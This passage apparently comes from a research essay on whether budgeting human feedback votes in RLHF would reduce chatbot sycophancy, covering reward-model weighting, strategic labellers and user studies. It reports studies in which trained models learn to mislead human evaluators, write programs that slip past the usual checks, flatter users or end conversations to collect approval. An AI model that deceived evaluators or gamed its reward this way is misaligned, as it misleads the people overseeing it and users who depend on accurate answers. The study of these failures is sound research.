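| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate. The question-answering models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and the programs avoided the mistakes people usually check for.

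In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being correct. Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, using the full passages, a newer language model and other fixes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

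The critics didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. Their criticism undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models much more misleading, but it has less bearing on how easily people are misled. Even before RLHF, evaluators who had three minutes approved more than 40% of the wrong answers to the questions.

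### What a budget would change

A budget would let a rater give no votes to the chatbot's reply to "Hello" instead of inventing a score. It could also discourage votes on pairs where she can hardly tell the answers apart. Both changes would mainly reduce noise. Based on estimates by Gao and colleagues, reducing noise could help a lot if more than 40% of the labels are wrong, but much less at the 16% error rate that InstructGPT's agreement figure implies. In Meta's experiment, removing disputed pairs didn't help at all. A budget would also leave the developer with fewer labels.

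Removing weak votes would reduce bias only if those votes lean towards flattery. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset offers a rough test, because the company dropped every comparison for which a worker had chosen the weakest available level of preference. In the remaining comparisons, people still preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points. Some of that preference was justified agreement with true claims, and nobody has compared the dropped votes with the rest. But if weak votes were the main source of the preference for agreement, the remaining gap might have been smaller.

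A budget might change how raters use their time, but it wouldn't give them new knowledge. A rater with 30 minutes for ten pairs could skim them all in ten minutes, then spend 20 checking the two answers she wants to support. She would still choose what to check by skimming, and a fluent mistake might not look worth checking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking tools and expert raters, which deal with the problem more directly.

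A feedback budget would also not settle strong differences of taste. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters considered one answer significantly better while others considered the other significantly better. Both groups would have reason to spend votes on such pairs, so the dispute would remain.

If a budget did leave mostly one-sided preferences, the reward model could become less stable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that Bradley-Terry predictions are very sensitive to small changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, suppose 2% of raters prefer answer b to answer c. If a model learns that 98% prefer a to b, it predicts an even split between a and c. If it learns 99.99% instead, a difference of about two percentage points, it predicts that more than 99% prefer a to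 c.

### Cheaper ways to record intensity

Developers can ask raters to mark an answer as "slightly better" or "significantly better", as MultiPref did. This takes one extra click and records the strength of the preference, which a plain choice does not. However, raters can still call every preference significant, and detailed scores can be unstable, as Ghafouri and colleagues' example of the "Hello" reply shows. Two or three levels may be enough, since a finer scale requires more precision than many raters have.

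A tie button records the weakest preferences, which a budget is supposed to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding a "don't know" option to opinion surveys changes the answers dramatically, so forced choices probably hide a lot of indifference. The Borda calculation can count a tie as half a win for each answer. A tie is also more informative than an unused credit, because it shows that the rater saw both answers and found them equal. However, a tired rater may press the button to avoid reading. Paying the same rate for ties as for other judgements would make this tempting, but paying less would encourage raters to invent preferences.

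Another option is to ask raters how confident they are and tie their pay to the answer. The programming part of Wen and colleagues' study shows how this can go wrong. Evaluators who claimed complete confidence earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, while those who said they were unsure earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked could therefore average $5 by claiming certainty. The researchers had deliberately discouraged unsure answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. An evaluator who could claim certainty for only a quarter of the programs would have a reason to save those claims for the cases she was surest about. Such a budget could improve on an unlimited scale, although it would still measure how sure she feels rather than whether she is right.

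Recording response times requires no extra work from raters. People tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better, so a long pause may indicate a close call. It may also mean that the answers were long or that the rater took a break, while a fast response could come from a strong preference or from not reading. A developer would have to adjust for the length of the answers and each rater's usual speed. Timing may also fail to reveal confusion. In Wu's experiment, people took about as long to justify a swapped answer they hadn't noticed as to justify one they had chosen.

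Showing raters a few items twice would help a developer interpret all of these signals, as well as budgeted votes. If a rater usually repeats her "significantly better" labels but often reverses her "slightly better" ones, the labels contain real information about how strong her preferences are. A developer could run the same check on items that received many credits and items that received few. The check would not reveal a stable taste for flattery, because a rater who always enjoys praise would favour it both times.

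## Turning budgeted feedback into a reward model

Standard reward model training would discard most of the information that a budget adds. If a rater puts 5 votes on one correction and 1 vote on another, ordinary Bradley-Terry training counts each as a single win.

No one appears to have trained a reward model on votes from a fixed personal allowance. In papers such as *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), an annotation budget is generally the total number of comparisons a developer can afford. But researchers have trained models on other measures of preference intensity, and they could use budgeted votes in the same ways.

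### Weights, margins and personal scores

Suppose a rater divides 100 quadratic credits among ten pairs of answers, and casts v votes for answer a over answer b. The simplest method is to multiply the usual penalty by v:

−v × log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

If each pair is weighted by its number of votes, a pair with 5 votes counts as much as five pairs with 1 vote each, and a pair with no votes has no effect. In an earlier example, 55 raters each cast one vote for an answer that agrees with a user's mistake, and 45 each cast two votes for the correction. Without weights, the best-fitting scores put the agreeing answer ahead by log(55/45), or 0.20. With weights, the correction leads by log(90/55), or 0.49.

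The developer should use votes, not credits, as the weights. A sincere rater who values one correction 2.5 times as much as another gives it 2.5 times as many votes, which use 6.25 times as many credits. Weighting by credits would exaggerate her strongest preferences.

A second method uses the votes to set a margin m that the gap between the two scores should exceed:

−log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b) − m)

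If the scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 2, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. A stricter version uses the squared error (r(a) − r(b) − m)², which pulls the gap towards m from either side. It would give a pair with no votes a target gap of zero, as if the rater had found the answers equally good, when she may only have had stronger preferences about other pairs.

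The third method gives each answer a personal score, such as its share of the user's votes, and trains the reward model to predict that score. A user who puts 6 of her 24 votes on an answer gives it a score of 0.25. This works for single answers as well as pairs, and stops people who cast many votes from dominating the data. However, shares shrink when a user has more good answers to choose from, so the developer must account for how many she saw.

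Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia compared using preference strength as a weight and as a margin in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than another, and the researchers converted these judgements to strengths of 1, 2 and 3. On RewardBench, the reward model with weights scored 92.7%, while the model with margins and the one that ignored strength both scored 91.5%. When all three started from a model that could already predict helpfulness ratings, the model with weights scored 93.7%, the one with margins 93.0% and the one that ignored strength 92.7%.

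Weighting by strength therefore improved the test result by about one percentage point. The test checks only which answer scores higher, so it could miss an improvement in the size of the gaps between scores. The labels were also unusually clean, with much less noise than one rater's votes would have. The researchers combined the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no overall preference. This raised agreement, measured by a version of kappa, from 0.49 to 0.88.

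The choice of weights is somewhat arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the penalty by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the answers are in quality. A large difference counts ten times as much as a small one, compared with three times in Nvidia's version. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that such numbers aren't based on a model of how people report the strength of a preference. It proposes that a rater says "slightly better" when the gap she perceives falls between two thresholds, and "much better" when it passes a higher one. Training finds the thresholds along with the scores. The resulting models predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time.

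Votes already come as numbers, but the number a preference gets depends on the rest of the batch as well as its strength. Suppose a rater prefers one correction by 4 points. If her batch of ten pairs has three with 4-point preferences, including this one, and seven with 1-point preferences, the correction gets about 5.4 votes. If she has a 4-point preference in all ten, it gets about 3.2. A threshold learned from the first batch would be wrong for the second.

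A developer could correct for this by putting the same reference pair in every batch. If a rater cares about another pair twice as much as the reference pair, that pair will get twice as many votes as the reference pair in either batch. But a careless vote on the reference pair would distort the whole batch.

### Learning from Reddit votes

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, trained language models using vote counts. VPO stands for vote-based preference optimisation. If one answer has v₁ votes and another has v₂, the method estimates the share of people who prefer the first as

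p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

where c is a constant that keeps small counts from producing extreme estimates. With c = 1, as in their experiments, 101 votes against 9 gives 0.91, 14 against 9 gives 0.60, and 15 against 14 gives 0.52. Ordinary training would record all three as plain wins.

The estimate then replaces the usual label:

−p × log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(r(b) − r(a))

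A soft label limits how far training pushes the two scores apart. The best-fitting gap is log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.3 for the lopsided vote and 0.06 for the close one. If a pair has only a plain label, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, so training can widen it indefinitely.

Cho and his co-authors used this penalty in direct preference optimisation. Their data came from Reddit, where people vote on comments without any budget. Each vote count was upvotes minus downvotes, plus one. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of the models before preference training. A model with 2.8 billion parameters won 57.1% of the time when trained with vote counts and 55.9% when trained with plain labels, a difference within the margin of error.

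In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 55.4% and 32.7%. But a simpler method that softened every label by the same amount, regardless of the votes, reached 52.1%. So most of the improvement seems to have come from preventing overconfidence, and only a few points from using the vote counts.

The formula would need changes for a feedback budget because it assumes that each vote comes from a different person. If an answer gets nine votes and the alternative gets none, the estimate is 0.91, whether one user cast all nine votes or nine users cast one each. Votes from nine users are much better evidence of what people in general prefer, so a developer should record the number of voters separately from the strength of their votes.

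Reddit comments also differ in how many people read them. A comment with 101 votes may be better than one with 9, or it may have been posted earlier. When neither answer has any votes, the formula gives 0.5, which is sensible because there is no evidence either way.

### What comparisons leave out

Collecting more plain comparisons can't fully replace measuring how strongly raters prefer an answer. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe one group of raters who are all indifferent between two answers, and another in which half strongly prefer the first answer and half strongly prefer the second. Both groups split 50–50, so one comparison per person can't tell them apart.

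Unanimous choices can also fail to show how much better one answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would score the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how consistently people would choose the same answer.

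Intensity matters in training because a model can't do its best on every prompt at once. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) give the example of a model that can't tell which of three questions it faces and has to use one approach for all of them. The table adds illustrative numbers to their example.

| Approach | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
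|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Careful | 9 | 9 | 5 | 23 | 3 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The careful approach has the highest total value, but standard RLHF would choose the quick one because it wins more comparisons. The quick approach wins by 1 point on the first two questions and loses by 5 on the third, but the comparisons don't show these margins.

Zhao and his co-authors prove that the problem is general. For any starting model and any method of training on comparisons alone, the trained model will fall far short, under some set of values, of the best model that training could have produced. The shortfall can be a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of approaches the model can take, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real preferences cause such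 a large loss.

A small amount of graded data removes most of the worst-case loss. The number of graded judgements needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of approaches. Raters could supply them by flagging especially bad answers or saying how strongly they prefer one answer to another. A developer might therefore keep a large set of ordinary comparisons and add a small set of budgeted votes. This would require votes that are comparable across questions, but budgeted votes are directly comparable only within one person's allowance.

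Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling raters to record a tie unless one answer is significantly better, but warn that this works only where a coarse measure of success is enough. A budget would similarly discourage votes on small differences.

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study how much a developer can learn from very few questions per person. They represent each person's tastes as a set of weights on features of an answer, such as its length or warmth. They prove that one comparison per person, collected from enough people, can identify the answer with the highest average value. These single comparisons can't show how unequally people value that answer. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, and so is one graded comparison, in which a person says whether her preference is strong or weak.

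This seems to contradict the argument that comparisons don't measure how strongly people feel, but the researchers assume that everyone's tastes are equally strong overall and that the developer can choose which features each comparison tests. A quadratic budget similarly treats everyone who uses all 100 credits as having equally strong tastes overall, since the squares of each person's votes add up to 100.

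### Putting a price on an improvement

An experiment by Whitfill and Slocum seems to be the closest anyone has come to training on budgeted feedback. They hired five people to judge more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. For each pair, the labellers chose the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. One labeller valued getting a full answer about data structures instead of an error message at 6.34. In another pair, the more formal of two explanations of the term "nuclear family" got a value of 0.13. The labellers reported that choosing an answer and naming a price took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

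The prices were hypothetical and had no cap, so a labeller could name a high price for every improvement. The paper mentions a fixed budget in an illustration, but its labelling instructions don't include one and its conclusion leaves the idea to future work.

In the clearest test, the researchers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which model she preferred overall. Training on her prices favoured that model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on her choices alone. This is direct evidence that recording the strength of a preference helps with trade-offs between prompts.

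They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the full dataset, using the squared-error method, and tested how often it favoured the preferred answer in new pairs. They also trained another model on plain choices.

| Test pairs | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
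| Preferred answer better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on prices made the model better at the cases people valued most and worse at judging style. This is mildly encouraging because flattery is partly a matter of style, but the experiment didn't measure flattery. The results are also fragile. Across all pairs, both models scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model trained on prices scored 65% and the other scored 50%. When they strengthened it, both scored 34%.

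A developer could fairly easily adapt this experiment to test budgets. One group of raters would name prices freely, another would divide a fixed sum among the same pairs, and a third would only choose. If the second group's labels didn't train a better model than the first group's, the budget would have added nothing.

### What a missing vote means

Raters who see a whole batch of pairs leave fairly clear records. Users are harder to interpret, because an answer without a vote may have been bad, unread or slightly worse than something else. The chance that a user votes for an answer is

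s × b × w

where s is the chance that she reads it, b is the chance that she still has votes if she does, and w is the chance that she then thinks it deserves one.

Suppose the three chances are 90%, 90% and 20% for an answer on Monday, and 60%, 30% and 50% for an answer on Friday. Monday's answer gets a vote 16% of the time and Friday's 9%. A reward model that counts every missing vote as a zero would score Monday's answer higher, although a reader with votes left is much more likely to think Friday's answer deserves one.

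The developer can correct for this with the log suggested earlier, which records the answers a user read while she still had votes. With it, the developer can leave out the cases where she couldn't have voted. In the remaining cases, the approval rates are 20% and 50%. Using these rates still assumes that people with votes left on Friday judge answers the same way as everyone else. They may be harder to please, which would explain why they have votes left.

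Even if she had votes left, a user may have withheld one because she preferred another answer. The developer can allow for this by treating each vote as a choice from everything the user could have voted for. For a single vote,

P(vote goes to a) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b) + … + e^t)

where the sum includes every answer on offer and t is the value of saving the vote. With two answers and no option to save, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

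Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and saving the vote has a value of 0. The user votes for the best answer 61% of the time and the second-best 22%. If the best answer is replaced the next week by one that scores 0, the user votes for the answer with a score of 1 48% of the time. The model can therefore give that answer the same score in both weeks, whereas a model trained to treat answers without a vote as zeros would learn that it was much worse in the first week.

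Saving a vote should become less valuable as the deadline approaches, so t has to depend on the time and votes remaining. A developer also can't tell from the reading log whether a user read an answer properly. It could check its assumptions by paying a random sample of users to judge some of the answers they hadn't voted for.

Recording everything on offer doesn't solve the earlier problem that a user may vote for the prompt that matters most to her rather than for the best answer. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't change which model is best, so a vote that reflects only the prompt's importance doesn't help choose between answers. To compare two answers to the same prompt, the developer has to show her both at least some of the time.

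Ge and colleagues found that silence can be useful. If people respond to a comparison only when they strongly prefer one answer, asking each person one question is enough to recover the distribution of tastes. In their model, the developer knows that the person saw the question, and the person responds only if her preference passes a fixed threshold. Under a budget, the threshold depends on which other answers she could vote for.

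### Who speaks when feedback is voluntary

Votes are also missing because some people never take part. People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to write online reviews than people with moderate ones. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues studied Glassdoor, where employees review their employers (*Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, 2018). The site offered some visitors access to other people's reviews in return for contributing, and the resulting reviews were less extreme than the voluntary ones.

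A limit on votes per person doesn't correct this kind of selection. Suppose 100 users in 1,000 love a chatbot's flattery and 900 mildly dislike it. If half of the first group and 2% of the second cast one vote each, the developer gets 50 votes for flattery and 18 against, so 74% of the votes favour something that 10% of users like. If a prompt persuaded 20% of the second group to vote, support would fall to 22%, much closer to the true 10%.

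A budget could make the problem worse, because managing an allowance takes effort and mildly dissatisfied users have little reason to bother. The developer could correct for different response rates if it knew them, but it can't calculate the rate among people who dislike flattery without knowing how many of the users who give no feedback also dislike it. A small random sample with a high response rate would help it estimate that number.

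### When fewer labels are enough

A budget leaves the developer with fewer labels, so it has to reduce bias enough to make up for the extra noise. For an average of n independent ratings, the expected squared error is

error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose free ratings have a bias of 0.2 towards flattery and a variance of 1, and a budget halves the bias. The table shows the results when the developer estimates a single average for all answers and when it estimates one for a narrow context, such as advice about a rare disease.

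| Estimate | Labels | Bias² | Variance / n | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average, free ratings | 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.0401 |
| Overall average, budgeted votes | 500 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Narrow context, free ratings | 20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Narrow context, budgeted votes | 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

The budget reduces the error in the overall average by more than two thirds, even though it removes 95% of the labels. With 10,000 labels, averaging has already removed almost all the noise, so even a small reduction in bias is worthwhile. If the bias fell only from 0.2 to 0.195, the 500 budgeted votes would still be about as accurate as the 10,000 free ratings.

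In the narrow context, the budget makes the error more than five times as large. The developer would need at least 13 budgeted votes there to do better than it would with 20 free ratings, so the budget would help only if it cut the number of labels by no more than about a third.

A reward model falls between these cases. It can apply what it learns about one disease to another, so having only two labels is less of a problem than the table suggests. But it may also learn from ordinary conversations to score reassurance highly, and then do the same where reassurance is dangerous. Budgeted votes may be especially scarce in those dangerous cases, because a user with five votes a week rarely has one left for an unusual question.

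Votes from the same person also tend to resemble each other. If 100 users cast five votes each, and any two votes by one user have a correlation of 0.25, the 500 votes carry about as much information as 250 independent ones. The overall error rises from 0.012 to 0.014, which hardly matters here but would matter more with fewer people.

The developer could also keep the free ratings and use the budgeted votes only to correct them. In the example, comparing the two overall averages would show that free ratings overrate flattery by about 0.1 relative to budgeted votes. Subtracting 0.1 from the average of the 20 free ratings in the narrow context would reduce its error from 0.09 to about 0.06. This works only if flattery inflates ratings by a similar amount in every context, which the developer would have to check in at least a few important ones.

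### Influence, strategy and fake accounts

Equal allowances don't guarantee equal influence. Under quadratic voting, one user can use 100 credits to cast 10 votes for a single answer, while another uses 100 credits to cast one vote for each of 100 answers. If the developer uses votes as weights, the second user has ten times as much total weight. Dividing each person's votes by her total fixes this, but it also gives full influence to someone who used a single credit carelessly.

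Any such adjustment requires the developer to know which votes came from the same person, and preference datasets often leave this out. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same overall percentages. A developer who deletes the identities can't recover them from the votes. A random code for each user would be enough, and wouldn't have to reveal the user's name.

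People may also vote strategically. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest labeller can, in the worst case, do almost unlimited damage to some existing training methods. In the paper's example, one labeller disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates her preference about a feature nobody cares about, which gives her more control over the features that matter. A budget would limit how much she could exaggerate, but she could still use all her votes where they had the most effect.

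The researchers prove that fully protecting against dishonesty, so that honesty is always a labeller's best strategy, can make the trained model k times worse than the best one, where k is the number of labellers. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem. In the worst case, a rule that nobody can manipulate has to follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and either kind of rule can ignore what most people want.

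One proposed compromise is to estimate a separate reward function for each person and take the median weight on each feature. Suppose five people's votes imply weights on praise of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0. The mean is 1.16, but the median is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the last person exaggerated her weight to 50. Under some further assumptions, including cautious estimates of each person's weights, this method leaves labellers with only a limited incentive to lie.

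The median is not well suited to a feedback budget. It requires estimating a separate reward function for each person, and at five votes a week, collecting enough judgements to do so would take a long time. If the fifth person sincerely cares that much about praise, or about avoiding it, the median also discards the intensity that the budget was supposed to reveal. A developer might use the median only as a check, looking more closely at features where it is far from the mean.

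A median offers no protection against someone who controls most of the accounts. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products could open thousands of accounts, each with a new allowance, or buy votes from real users, as authors did on Steemit. The developer could withhold the allowance from new accounts until they have a normal history of use, but this would only delay a patient attacker. Manipulation by paid raters is easier to catch, because the developer knows who they are and can give several of them the same pairs to see whose votes differ from the rest.

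## Flattery that people value even when feedback is scarce

A feedback budget still rewards flattery if people value it more than the other answers they could vote for. No study appears to have rationed people's votes to test whether they do. The closest large-scale evidence comes from Meta's chatbot, where users rarely gave approval even though nothing limited how often they could.

### Hearts for a cheerful chatbot

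People gave about one heart per 1,000 messages, so someone who received 100 messages a week would give one every ten weeks on average. A cap of five hearts a week would therefore have changed little, unless a few people gave most of the hearts.

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more closely linked to users coming back. When a new user's rate of hearts on her first day was 10 percentage points higher, her odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the rate of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds.

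They raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% in the reward model's training data, so that the model had enough examples to learn from. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward based on annotators' choices, weighted at 0.7, and a safety reward, weighted at 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

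| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | About 1,000 | 9.7% more | 28% more |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is real but smaller than "16%" suggests, and no user rated helpfulness directly.

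The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while its answers stayed about the same length. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a chat. The version with the largest weight on hearts learned to end conversations early, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who kept typing gibberish.

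A budget would probably reduce some of this. A heart on a farewell is close to a thank-you, and users with only a few hearts might save them for answers that had helped them. But hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may have come for a warm reply and would then have good reason to give it one of their few hearts.

The heart model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone and style. They didn't measure whether the chatbot agreed with more false claims, and cheerfulness isn't the same as flattery. The study shows that a rare signal that takes some effort to give can still favour pleasant answers over useful ones. It can't show what people would do under a budget, because no user had to give up one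 heart to leave another.

Paid tips or awards would make approval even more costly, but a payment shows only that the payer cares about something. Someone who treats a chatbot as a close friend might tip it every night, while someone whose tax return it corrected might never think to tip it.

### Being told you are right

Experiments on flattery show more directly how much people like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, each participant imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read one reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a supportive or critical chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives.

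People who received support rated the reply's quality 0.46 to 0.90 points higher on a seven-point scale and were 0.61 to 0.96 points more willing to return for similar advice. They also believed 25% to 62% more strongly that they were in the right, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

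Many participants described the supportive chatbot as "objective" or "fair". This is a problem for a feedback budget, because users who mistake agreement for impartiality may think they are using a scarce vote to reward accuracy. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their ratings of it, but supportive replies influenced their judgement just as much as when they weren't told.

These experiments probably overstate the appeal of flattery compared with ordinary honest answers, because they had no neutral reply. In the live conversations, the instructions required one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some people may have rated the critical chatbot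 lower because it was unfair to them. Each participant also judged only one reply and could rate it as highly as they liked.

Studies that compare flattering replies with less flattering ones find a limit to how much flattery people want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants were least satisfied with a chatbot designed to be objective, rating it 3.76. They rated the ordinary version 4.41, and their satisfaction with two more flattering versions did not differ significantly from that. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirming replies than for critical ones, but lower again for sycophantic replies.

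People seem to like agreement until it becomes obvious flattery. Under a limited feedback budget, gushing praise for a bad business plan might quickly lose votes, while a calm endorsement of the same plan might keep them. A developer who saw the gushing praise lose votes could take this as a sign that the budget was working.

### One choice among three chatbots

Choosing between chatbots requires people to give something up, whereas rating them doesn't. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Participants then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to, which is much like having a single vote for three answers. The affirming chatbot received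 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% under an even split.

Those who picked it tended to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In another of the paper's experiments, 391 people each talked to either the affirming or the neutral chatbot. The affirming one got clearly higher ratings for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, but not for information.

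This result counts against the proposal, because people who saw the alternatives and could choose only one mostly chose flattery. But the researchers asked which chatbot people would like to talk to, so it was natural for them to consider how pleasant each one had been. If people had been told to give their one vote to the best advice, the affirming chatbot might have lost much of its lead. A developer who tries a budget should therefore tell users what the votes are for. The study also counted every choice equally, so it doesn't show whether people who preferred to be challenged felt more strongly than those who preferred flattery.

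*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no such preference for extra flattery. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Most of the decisions could affect someone's pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then usually discussed the decision with a chatbot before deciding. Even without special instructions, 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning. Instructing it to make people feel confident in their leaning raised this to 77%.

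After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. The researchers carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants, so a careless answer could have a small consequence. Participants chose the same chatbot about 65% of the time. Extra flattery lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It also lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

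The two studies are fairly easy to reconcile. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutral and challenging replies, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. The conversations also served different purposes. Someone deciding how to invest wants to know which option will pay more, and flattery leaves less room for that information, whereas someone describing a quarrel with her sister may mainly want to be understood.

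### When the stakes are higher

A budget moves influence towards the prompts that people care about most, so it matters whether people like agreement more or less when the stakes are high. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found opposite patterns in two datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preference for the more agreeable answer fell from 12.5 percentage points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones. In Chatbot Arena, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, it stayed close to zero.

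Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of low-stakes and high-stakes pairs, and a budget leads people to cast twice as many votes on the high-stakes ones. If their choices stay the same, the average preference for agreement would fall from 7.7 points to 6.1 in HH-RLHF but rise from about 12.1 to 13.5 in Chatbot Arena.

One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters are real users asking their own questions, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user. A person with a real problem has more reason to dislike hearing that she caused it. If this is the explanation, feedback budgets would protect against flattery better with paid raters than with users. But the datasets differ in other ways, and people may be willing to spend more votes on agreement with true claims when the stakes are high.

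Ratings of real conversations also suggest that people approve of agreement in sensitive situations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) searched a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for her or take over personal decisions. The most common severe form was a risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The risks were concentrated in personal areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health. In some cases, the chatbot emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting her. In others, it wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word.

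The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this pattern was consistent across topics.

The comparison is limited because users rated whole conversations, and we don't know how they would have rated a more careful response to the same message. A ready-made text message also isn't flattery, even if relying on it is unwise. And since thumbs-up were unlimited, we can't tell from the study which of these votes people would have kept under a budget. Still, a woman who asks what to do about her marriage probably cares more about that conversation than about one on a recipe, so if she had five votes for the week, she could easily give one to the marriage advice.

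Thumbs data are usually only part of what a developer trains on, and the rest may offset some of this approval. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses and had a model answer each one 32 times. They then applied best-of-N selection using one of Anthropic's own reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering responses, so the reward model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers or correct for it.

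### Approval and regret

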